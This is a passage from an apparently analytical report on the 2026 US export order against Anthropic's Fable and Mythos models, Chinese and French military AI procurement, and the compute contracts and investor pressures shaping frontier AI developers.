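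Whatever its legal basis, the order was easy to enforce because the models ran on Anthropic's servers, and the company cut off access within hours. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, which software lacks. That is true of software that people can copy, and earlier American controls on encryption largely failed. A hosted model has a chokepoint in the developer's servers, but Commerce could not have recalled a model that people had already downloaded.

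### A supplier the state excluded and wanted

Hegseth welcomed the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to exclude Anthropic. Yet Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Government agencies were among the institutions that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June.

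On 5 June, a week before the export order, the White House told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their products. The export order then punished a developer because its limits on public use were too weak. The two actions can be consistent, because a state that regards a model as something like a weapon will want to use it freely and keep it away from others. As Judge Lin pointed out, the agency's use of Mythos is harder to reconcile with the Pentagon's stated fear of sabotage.

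The two demands give a developer reason to make separate versions of each model, one with few restrictions for the government and one with many for everyone else. Anthropic already had this arrangement with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It did not protect the company, because the government thought people could use the more restricted version to gain the abilities of the less restricted one.

### Allies and customers

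Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the order removed it within days. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Cyber Security News. European officials and other allies were frustrated at now depending on decisions in Washington. The first list of approved users contained only American organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) also reports that American officials had worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company.

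The G7 countries, whose leaders were meeting in France that week, discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. Chatham House warned that this would make other countries fear a growing gap in cybersecurity. It also objected that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments use to decide what is dangerous. As written, the June order applied to the British institute that had just helped test Fable 5.

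Business customers lost the model even if all their staff were American. Many had built Fable 5 into their own software and had to find every internal tool or sales system that sent it requests. The National Law Review pointed out that if Anthropic had restored access for Americans only, employers would also have needed to keep foreign staff from using the model indirectly. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, agreeing with Anthropic that the government had overstated the threat.

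The order also came shortly after Anthropic confidentially filed for its stock market listing. Kahn (2026) suggested in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order might make investors doubt that the company could stay at the frontier if the government kept restricting its models.

### Review before release

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to show their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, but companies lobbied against it. The order made participation voluntary and gave agencies until August to create a formal process for assessing cyber capabilities.

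OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.6, followed a stricter procedure than the order required. The company showed the model's capabilities to the government before releasing it. On 26 June, the day access to Mythos 5 was partly restored, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 at the government's request only to a small group of partners, whose names it had already given to officials. The Next Web reports that each customer was approved individually. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process, and said that such reviews were not sustainable.

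OpenAI therefore acted on a request and a temporary understanding, not under a licence. It had just seen Commerce shut down a competitor's models, and HSF Kramer asks how voluntary the review can be after that. The same invitation was open to Google, Meta and xAI, but Anthropic's commitments do not bind them, and the review of one OpenAI model does not establish that these companies must wait for clearance.

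Google joined Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft in drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic proposed four measures: how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the method Amazon reported would score low on at least the first measure. A shared scale would give governments a more consistent basis for deciding when to act, although the companies drafting it would also be subject to it.

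Reviewing a model before release would not necessarily prevent another recall. The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model was released, but withdrew it three days after release, when new evidence arrived.

### Safety regulation or leverage

The case for safety regulation begins with the government's evidence, which came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Commerce acted quickly, opened talks, and lifted the controls after Anthropic changed the safeguards. Four days before Commerce lifted them, OpenAI had also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that stopping access first and settling the technical argument later is the conservative choice when a model might help foreign attackers. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos made that choice easier to defend.

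In an essay days before the letter, Amodei had also argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's main complaint in June was that the order lacked such protection, since the company had received only verbal evidence and no published standard.

Critics who see the order as leverage point out that Anthropic was in court against the Pentagon, that officials had attacked its leaders in public, and that other models with similar abilities stayed on sale. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to control those models in the same way. Hegseth's reaction suggests that at least one senior official welcomed the result, but it does not show that he influenced Lutnick. Officials also pressed OpenAI, which weakens the claim that only Anthropic faced pressure,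 but OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties. One innocent explanation for the difference is that GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale, so officials could ask for a delay and did not need a recall.

In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick when officials had first raised the problem with Anthropic, whether they gave it a chance to fix the model, and whether Commerce had tested other developers' models against the same standard. The answers to these questions would best help decide between these accounts. They would support Sacks if they showed that Anthropic ignored an early warning, and the critics if they showed that officials knew GPT-5.5 could do the same things and chose not to restrict it.

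The evidence so far suggests that a real security worry probably started the episode, since the Amazon report existed and the government dropped the controls fairly soon. That worry does not explain why the order covered every foreigner in the world or why Lutnick gave no reasons. The terms for lifting the controls also went well beyond the reported flaw, covering future models, staff and computing capacity. By July officials had this influence over Anthropic, though they may not have planned to gain it.

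## Chinese and European developers between state and market, 2023 to 2026

The June 2026 export order gave European officials a new reason to want AI suppliers of their own. By then the armed forces of China and France were already buying AI from domestic companies, and two Chinese developers had listed in Hong Kong, ten months before Anthropic listed in New York. States and investors therefore put pressure on developers outside the United States too, but it is harder to see how. American lawsuits made contract clauses and officials' emails public, whereas the evidence on China and France consists mostly of tenders, announcements and investor documents, which show what a buyer wanted or what a company chose to disclose.

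### What the Chinese military buys

China's leaders want the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to draw on civilian technology companies, a policy called military-civil fusion. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Of the 1,560 winners, 338 had won at least two contracts, and almost three-quarters of these 338 were companies that reported no state ownership. However, eleven of the top fifteen winners were state-owned companies and research institutes with defence ties.

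McFaul and his colleagues work at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. An earlier CSET study of 273 suppliers also found that most were private companies founded after 2010, but that many had received money, staff or equipment from the state. So a company that reports no state ownership may still depend on the government.

The published contracts are small, averaging about $256,000 across the 2,090 notices that give a price. Those notices total $535.5 million, while the Pentagon's four awards of July 2025 had a combined ceiling of $800 million. This comparison understates Chinese spending because the sample leaves out classified purchases. The sample also includes virtual reality, logistics systems and autonomous vehicles, so it is weak evidence about frontier models in particular.

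According to McFaul and colleagues, companies have reason to bid for such small sums because a public contract can lead to unpublished ones with little competition and better margins than civilian work, and because registered military suppliers receive subsidies. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* also cites tax incentives.

CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examines the requests the PLA issues before awarding contracts. It covers more than 9,000 requests from 2023 and 2024, according to Rescana's *Learning about China's Military AI Wish List From Open Source Supply Chain*. Most have small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. A supplier with three months has to adapt something it already sells and has little time to test it. But many of these projects are probably experiments, so rushing them is less dangerous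 than rushing a system into deployment.

Researchers get very different totals depending on how they search. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) flagged only 1,617 tenders among more than 850,000 records since 2020, because it looked for two Chinese words meaning "smart" or "intelligent". The difference between its total and CSET's doesn't show whether Chinese demand is growing. Within CSET's sample, awards rose from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024.

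The contracts in the CSET sample drew bids from 3,789 organisations, so the PLA could easily replace a company that declined to take part. Each supplier therefore has little bargaining power, but the PLA seldom needs to force a company to work with it.

### Models the army can download

DeepSeek's models are popular with Chinese military buyers. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period in 2025 in which the PLA requested tools based on them. Reuters saw a dozen such tenders from that year but only one that mentioned Alibaba's rival model, Qwen, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen, according to The Jerusalem Post's copy of the story. CSET also found requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the speech technology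 company iFlytek, according to ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

This is good evidence that the PLA wants DeepSeek's models, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek agreed to supply them. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a defence contractor can download a model and adapt it without asking, as researchers linked to the PLA did with Meta's Llama. A tender also doesn't prove that anyone delivered a working product. Reuters could not establish whether suppliers had built everything in the patents and tenders it reviewed, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

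DeepSeek did not answer Reuters's questions about military use. It may be working with the PLA, or it may have no part in what contractors do with its models. Either way, it has a commercial reason to stay silent, because the United States restricts trade with companies it believes help China's military.

### Trade restrictions and chips

Zhipu, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, has faced such restrictions since 16 January 2025, when the US Commerce Department added it and nine of its subsidiaries to the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send listed organisations goods, software or technology covered by US export controls. American officials alleged that Zhipu was working with China's military, according to eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China's 'AI Tigers' With Hong Kong IPO*.

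Zhipu told investors that the listing had done it no material harm because it had not relied on anything the rules covered. eWeek reports that the listing limited Zhipu's access to some American technology and suppliers. Both statements can be true, since Zhipu could lose access to products it was not using. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* reports that Zhipu rents much of its computing and that all the cloud suppliers it disclosed are Chinese.

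In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for some advanced chips bound for China case by case, but it kept the restrictions on companies on the Entity List, according to Kharon's *Managing Export Controls Compliance Across Advanced Technology Sectors*. Zhipu, which is on the list, therefore gained less from the change than its unlisted Chinese rivals. Another rule, suspended until 10 January 2027, would extend the restrictions to companies majority-owned by listed organisations.

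Zhipu has since promoted its use of Chinese chips. In its 2025 results the company, under its registered name Knowledge Atlas, claimed that its models run about as efficiently on them as on the best foreign chips. This is its own assessment, and it covers running models, not training them. American restrictions and a Chinese government that wanted to rely less on foreign technology would both push Zhipu towards domestic chips, so it is unclear from the change alone which mattered more. Official orders to buy Chinese chips, keep engineers from travelling abroad or turn away foreign investors would be much stronger evidence of state steering.

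Neither the American nor the Chinese government has fully separated Chinese AI from American chips. DeepSeek trained models on American-designed chips, according to ETO. The Taipei Times reported that the PLA and its affiliates were still looking for Nvidia chips in 2025, including some under export control.

### State customers and private investors

Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. The offer price valued the company at HK$51.8 billion, or $6.7 billion, according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). MiniMax, which makes chatbots, a video generator and an AI companion app, listed the same month. Both companies were spending several times their income on research.

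| | Zhipu, 2024 | MiniMax, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 312 million yuan (about $43 million) | About $31 million |
| Research and development | 2.2 billion yuan (about $300 million) | $189 million |
| Net loss | 2.96 billion yuan (about $410 million) | $465 million |
| Main source of revenue | Models installed on customers' own computers | Consumer products, above all the companion app |

The state matters far more to Zhipu's business than to MiniMax's. ChinaTalk reports that telecommunications companies, most of them state-owned, provided 13.6% of Zhipu's revenue from installed models in 2025, and other public-sector customers provided 29.4%. Installed models brought in about 85% of Zhipu's revenue in the first half of that year. If the figures cover the same months, these customers provided roughly 36% of Zhipu's total revenue.

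Chen reports in *Zhipu makes AI products using LLMs* that Zhipu also raised 2 billion yuan in a single year, mostly from government sources. Chinese officials could therefore put pressure on Zhipu without issuing an order, by buying less or investing elsewhere. But the company's dependence may be falling. Revenue from customers who use its models over the internet almost quadrupled in 2025, according to Stockopedia, and the share of revenue from installed models fell from 84% to 74%.

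Investors have also become an important source of money. Zhipu lost 4.72 billion yuan in 2025, more than six times its revenue. Part of the loss was an accounting charge on rights held by earlier investors, and the adjusted loss was 3.18 billion yuan. Zhipu was not about to run out of money when it listed, since at the end of October 2025 it had 8.9 billion yuan in cash, short-term investments and bank credit, enough for about 27 months at the rate it spent in the first half of the year.

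Wu and Singh report in *China's Zhipu AI plans to apply for Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board listing* that the share price later rose to more than ten times the offer price, valuing the company at about $83 billion. That is almost 800 times its 2025 revenue. Zhipu plans to sell new shares in Shanghai equal to 2% to 8% of its capital. At that valuation, even 2% would raise about $1.7 billion, three times what it raised in Hong Kong. Its managers therefore have a strong reason to avoid anything that would disappoint investors before the sale, such as a long delay to a new model, though this doesn't show that they have acted on it.

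Governments also influence where developers get their money. Since January 2025, an American rule has banned some investments in Chinese AI and required investors to report others. MiniMax warned that the rule could make it harder to raise money from Americans. The largest dollar investor in its offering was the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a state fund, which invested $65 million.

### Safety in the listing documents and in promises

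Anthropic warned at length about catastrophic risks in its stock market filing. Zhipu's summary of twelve main risks for investors included fast technical change, reliance on outside computing and changing Chinese regulation, but not misuse of its models or loss of control over them. MiniMax discussed misuse, mostly as a threat to its reputation and a source of legal claims. It also warned that the authorities might make it restrict or withdraw products if users created illegal content. These differences are weak evidence of how careful each company is, because listing rules and lawyers' habits differ between New York and Hong Kong.

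MiniMax's warning also points to a safeguard that the Chinese state demands. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services make a provider responsible for the content its service produces, and a developer cannot drop that duty by rewriting its own policies. But a model that avoids illegal content can still help a skilled attacker, so compliance with content rules is weak evidence that a model is free of the dangers that American safety frameworks cover.

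Zhipu presents itself as the major Chinese developer most serious about safety as the term is used abroad, and it was the only Chinese company to sign the international Seoul commitments on safety frameworks in 2024, according to ChinaTalk. The best evidence that it is keeping those commitments would be test results for particular models, or a release it delayed because of such results.

The timing of any such test matters more for Zhipu than for a company that keeps its models on its own servers. When Zhipu launched GLM-4.5, its main model in mid-2025, it also published the weights. It cannot change or recall downloaded copies, so it would have to find any dangerous capability before release.

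### Mistral and the French armed forces

France's armed forces ministry has a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a developer based in Paris. The agreement, announced on 8 January 2026, lets the armed forces and bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission use Mistral's models, software and services, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, oversees it. The agreement runs for three years and includes AI assistants and document search tools, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. Framework agreements usually set the terms for later orders, so this one doesn't reveal how much France will spend. It builds on a 2025 cooperation agreement, according to gend.co's *Mistral AI wins French defence AI framework agreement*.

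Mistral said its products would run on France's own infrastructure to ensure "full control over critical data and technologies", as Marchandon reported for Reuters. The month before, France's defence procurement agency had given Airbus a €50 million framework contract to put AI into weapon and information systems. One aim was to rely less on non-European suppliers, according to SatNews' *Airbus Defence and Space Awarded €50 Million Framework to Integrate Sovereign AI* (2025).

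The argument for national suppliers is that a foreign government can cut off a foreign model. The June 2026 order had that effect, though the risk could have seemed far-fetched when France signed these agreements. A model on French computers would keep working through such an order. France would also avoid sending military data abroad or having to accept an American company's views on how French soldiers may use AI.

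Relying on a national supplier also has drawbacks. If the best American models are much more capable than Mistral's, French forces would give up some performance for independence. They might still need American-designed chips to run Mistral's models. A ministry that relies on one domestic developer may also find that developer hard to replace, as the Pentagon found with Claude.

Demand for national suppliers could also affect safety by changing how many developers compete. In the 2013 race model, more teams usually mean more danger. A government that pays a developer because it is French or Chinese may keep it in a race it would otherwise leave. The effect is probably small while that developer is well behind the leaders, because they don't need to cut safety to stay ahead of it. The effect would grow if public money helped the developer catch up.

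### Who can refuse

Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon publicly and challenge its exclusion in court. Mistral has agreed to work with the French armed forces, but the agreement does not show what would happen if the company objected to a particular use. Comparing the two cases would require knowing the terms on permitted uses in Mistral's contract and the powers French law gives the government over a supplier that refuses.

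Chinese procurement records list the companies that bid and won. If a developer didn't bid, the records don't show whether it disapproved of the project or had never heard of the tender. They also don't show whether an official called afterwards to ask why it hadn't bid. Public refusals may be rare because companies fear the state, because they support its aims or because nobody has asked them for anything they would refuse.

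It is easier to compare how much control each developer keeps after the military has its model.

| Developer | How the military gets the model | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | From the cloud, with OpenAI's own filters | Change the filters, check for breaches, end the contract if the government breaks it |
| Anthropic, until its exclusion | Installed in the Pentagon's classified cloud | Complain, or decline to supply the next model; it could not see prompts or switch the model off |
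| Mistral | Installed on French infrastructure | Depends on the contract, but France controls the computers |
| DeepSeek | Contractors can download the weights | Very little, except keep future models private |

If DeepSeek announced that it opposed military use, the PLA's contractors could keep using the models they already have. France's wish for full control pushes Mistral partly toward the same position. A government that holds its own copy of a model has less reason to fear a supplier's refusal, and so less reason to punish it, but the developer loses most of its power to enforce limits on use.

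## Suppliers that are also investors and rivals, 2025 to 2026

France wants Mistral's models on its own computers so that nobody abroad can cut off access. OpenAI and Anthropic can't protect themselves this way because they rent most of their computing capacity. Several of their suppliers also own shares in them, sell their models and develop competing ones.

| Company | Supplies computing or chips to | Owns part of | Sells the models of | Competing models |
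|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Both | Both | Both | Its own, through its cloud |
| Google | Mainly Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Gemini |
| Microsoft | Both | Both | Both | The MAI family, since June 2026 |
| Nvidia | Both | Both | Neither | Few; it mainly sells chips |
| Broadcom | Both | Anthropic | Neither | None |
| SpaceX | Anthropic | No reported stake | Neither directly | Grok |

SpaceX is the most unusual supplier on the list. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* recalls that Elon Musk called Claude "misanthropic and evil" in February 2026. Three months later, SpaceX, his company, agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre in Memphis.

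### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Anthropic's contracts kept growing while it prepared its stock market listing. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported that a confidential draft of its S-1 listed minimum payments of $111.1 billion to Google and $31.4 billion to Microsoft. By 2 November those minimums had risen to $121.3 billion and $44.9 billion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The SpaceX deal grew faster. Verdict's *Anthropic secures $45bn SpaceX deal for Claude AI computing power* reported that it was worth $1.25 billion a month in May, or nearly $45 billion in all. By October its ceiling was $120.5 billion.

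Most of the terms below come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in rent for Google-designed chips | Five-year leases | Only on default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not correct it |
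| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion; about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice after January or March 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not correct it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only for a serious uncorrected breach or undelivered capacity |
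| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda does not secure its data centre in time |

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum amounts "regardless of actual usage", according to the draft that Mowshowitz quotes. Spread evenly over the contract terms, the three minimums total about $2.9 billion a month, but the actual payments start lower because the capacity arrives in stages.

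Anthropic told investors that it needs such contracts because computing is scarce. Infobae reported that in the third quarter of 2026 demand exceeded the capacity Anthropic had under contract, and the company spent $5 billion on short-term computing at much higher prices. Anthropic also says that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips, has at times been unable to meet demand. A general shortage therefore explains much of the difficulty. FinanzNachrichten's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) relays another explanation, that the big cloud companies have become reluctant to supply a company they see as a competitor, though they had just agreed to supply it with more than $270 billion of computing.

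Anthropic is trying to depend less on its rivals. Its software can divide work among four kinds of chip, and under a plan called Anthropic Direct the company leases chips itself and pays other companies for buildings and electricity, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*.

### Selling through a competitor

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their own cloud customers. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The cloud providers kept about 16 cents of each dollar in 2025, according to a Reuters calculation in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

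Anthropic warns that cloud providers may favour their own models. For example, a hospital group that buys Claude through Amazon can choose Amazon's models from the same account, and Amazon can list its own models first, discount them or bundle them with storage. According to the S-1, cloud providers can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, so Amazon would know roughly how large a discount it would need to offer.

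Amazon would lose a great deal by damaging Anthropic's business, because it earns money from renting computing capacity to Anthropic, distributing Claude and owning shares in the company. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income before tax, mainly from its investment in Anthropic, according to Lu (2026), in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*. It could still encourage a few customers to use its own models instead.

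### OpenAI's looser tie to Microsoft

OpenAI spent these two years getting out of its exclusive relationship with Microsoft. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's cloud business (Directions on Microsoft, 2026), and OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Azure services. The next month OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon, according to Techzine's *OpenAI ends exclusive partnership with Microsoft, AWS welcomes models*. In February 2026 Amazon said it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which planned to sell products through Amazon's cloud. Microsoft thought this might breach its exclusive rights and considered suing.

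The two companies settled the matter on 27 April. Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI, in *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP*, published the same main terms:

- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud, though they normally appear on Azure first;
- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively;
- Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its revenue;
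- OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

Microsoft had been paying OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are also 20%.

The last term removed what was left of the clause that had once kept AGI out of Microsoft's licence. The October 2025 agreement had already let the licence continue after AGI, subject to safety guardrails. By April 2026, the clause mainly affected OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which OpenAI could have stopped once an expert panel confirmed that it had reached AGI. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a financial reason to dispute the announcement. Removing these incentives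 may help both companies describe their models honestly. It also meant that commercial bargaining had fully removed a limit that OpenAI's founders had thought important.

Microsoft and OpenAI still depend heavily on each other. Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, which Lu estimates was about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, discuss OpenAI accounts in which close to half of $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft. Microsoft has hedged by investing in Anthropic and Mistral, and in June it released seven models of its own. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, links this to the revised agreement, which left Microsoft free to compete directly.

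OpenAI has hedged too. It is developing its own chip with Broadcom and expects to share the cost of Stargate, a $500 billion data centre plan, with SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX. Having more suppliers gives it more freedom only if it can pay them all, but its finance chief has said she doesn't see how it can afford the infrastructure it has promised to buy, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft's alliance fractures as cloud exclusivity deal ends*.

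### When suppliers finance their customers

In November 2025 Nvidia pledged to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft pledged up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure computing, much of it on Nvidia's chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*. Some of the investors' money could thus return to them as sales, an arrangement called circular financing, though the two investments could cover at most half of the Azure bill.

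The chip designer AMD, a rival of Nvidia, agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and sell it tens of billions of dollars' worth of servers, according to CNA's *Anthropic to rent AI computing power from Nscale for $45 billion*. Nvidia's role in the Lambda contract is more complicated, because it owns shares in Lambda, sells it chips and holds the lease on the Texas data centre where Lambda will run them for Anthropic, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic’s $35 billion Lambda Deal*.

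Broadcom took on more of the risk. On 26 October Anthropic announced a $63 billion arrangement in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys equipment from Broadcom and leases it to Anthropic. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, if Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers the gap between 72.5% of the debt and whatever the equipment sells for. If $40 billion were owed and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion.

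Manufacturers have long helped customers finance purchases, and there is nothing improper in that. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thinks Broadcom has to offer such financing to compete with Nvidia. The worry is that everyone's finances come to depend on the same forecast of AI demand. If demand disappoints, a supplier loses sales, the value of its shares in the customer and the money it guaranteed, all at once. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School says such guarantees can protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

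Another Broadcom agreement ties Anthropic's borrowing terms to its revenue. Anthropic can issue up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom to cover its lease payments, normally at 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the notes may convert into shares at 85% of the market price. The higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest on the full amount. A delayed release that caused Anthropic to miss those conditions would therefore make its debt more expensive, whatever the reason for the delay.

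### Access as a competitive weapon

Cursor is a program that software engineers use to write code with the help of AI models. After SpaceX bought it, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date. A developer has some reason to do this when a competitor buys one of its customers, because the competitor could learn how engineers use the models and might train its own models on the answers. But the customer's users lose a product they had chosen, and other companies that build on OpenAI's models learn that they may lose access if their owner changes.

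Anthropic would run a greater risk than OpenAI if it tried the same thing, because SpaceX could respond by ending its computing contracts with Anthropic. OpenAI buys much less from SpaceX, its competitor's owner.

In September, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the main website where people share open-weight models, for almost $13 billion, and promised to keep the site open, according to The Next Web. OpenAI and Anthropic sell most of their models from servers, so they would lose little if Nvidia broke that promise. Developers that publish weights, including Chinese developers, would lose more. The site's owner can also remove a dangerous model or restrict who downloads it. Nvidia has a commercial reason to do either rarely, because it sells more chips when more people run models.

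Apple controls a different route to customers, because it decides which model its own assistant uses. The Information (2026) reported in March that Apple can "distill" Google's large Gemini model, which means training smaller models on its answers. Small models can run on a phone. If Apple runs them there, the requests will not pass through filters on Google's servers, and Apple will be responsible for the safeguards.

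### What competition authorities found

The FTC's January 2025 staff report on the cloud partnerships also warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to change cloud providers and could limit other companies' access to computing and skilled engineers. It did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. In March 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could not investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had not gained control of the company.

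Later evidence supports the FTC staff's concern about switching costs. Anthropic says in its S-1 that moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient. Exclusivity has become less of a danger, because OpenAI can now sell through any cloud and Anthropic sells through all three major clouds. Anthropic tells investors that its ties to the cloud companies have already attracted antitrust scrutiny and could attract more.

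Neither authority was asking about safety. Breaking up these partnerships might reduce a rival's power over a developer, but it might also leave more developers racing, each with less money.

### How suppliers could affect safety decisions

Fixed costs make delay expensive, but the expense depends on the kind of pause. Suppose Anthropic finishes a model in March and its testers want to hold it back until May. Anthropic owes its suppliers the same amount for April either way. It still earns money from its older models, so it loses only the extra sales the new model would have brought and any customers who leave for a rival.

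A pause in training might cost Anthropic little in the short run, or even save it money on short-term computing, if customers want more computing than it has. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If Anthropic stopped some of that work, it could sell customers part of the freed capacity. This would change if the large deliveries due from 2027 gave Anthropic more capacity than its customers wanted. Its minimum payments would then go toward idle machines, and managers would have a stronger reason to keep training.

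When a cloud company resells a model, no single company controls all the safeguards. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse dangerous requests, but the cloud company bills the customer and may know more about the customer's identity. A hacker whom Anthropic has banned might return through a cloud account in another company's name, and Anthropic might need the cloud company's records to detect this. The cloud company earns fees on usage, so stricter checks would reduce its sales, but it also has a reputation to protect and often a large security team.

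Microsoft's licence could similarly complicate a decision by OpenAI to pause a release. The published terms don't make clear whether Microsoft could still use a finished model in its own products if OpenAI held it back because of its risks. This matters more now that Microsoft competes with OpenAI for customers.

A rival that controls supply could threaten to withdraw it. SpaceX can give notice once the first fixed period ends in January 2027, and the contracts could then end as early as late April and late June, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Responding to an unconfirmed report in November that the arrangement would not last beyond mid-2027, Musk said that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. SpaceX could also lose a large source of revenue, since one customer, reportedly Anthropic,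 provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter, according to IBTimes UK.

Anthropic can cancel its deal with SpaceX, so the deal adds less to its fixed costs, but SpaceX can cancel too. The Broadcom leases bind both sides except in a default, which makes the supply safer but the payments harder to avoid. A developer that wanted to be able to stop training would prefer contracts that it alone could cancel, but few suppliers would offer them while computing capacity is scarce.

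These terms create incentives, but by themselves they aren't evidence that a supplier changed a safety decision. The best documented case of a supplier affecting a safeguard is still Amazon's report on Fable 5 in June 2026, after which Anthropic built a new classifier. The pressure on Anthropic came from the Commerce Department's order, not from a threat to withhold computing or money, and the result was a stricter safeguard. Amazon's several roles gave people grounds to suspect it of almost any motive, but as an investor it had little to gain from Anthropic's newest models being offline for 18 days.

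## Stock market listings and the pressure of investors, June to December 2026

Developers with computing bills this large need more money than their customers yet provide. In 2026 three of them had to decide whether to raise it by selling shares to the public. SpaceX, which owned xAI, listed in June. OpenAI postponed its listing in September, a decision Sam Altman defended on safety grounds. Anthropic, which listed in November, told investors that its unusual structure would let it put safety ahead of their returns.

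### Three decisions

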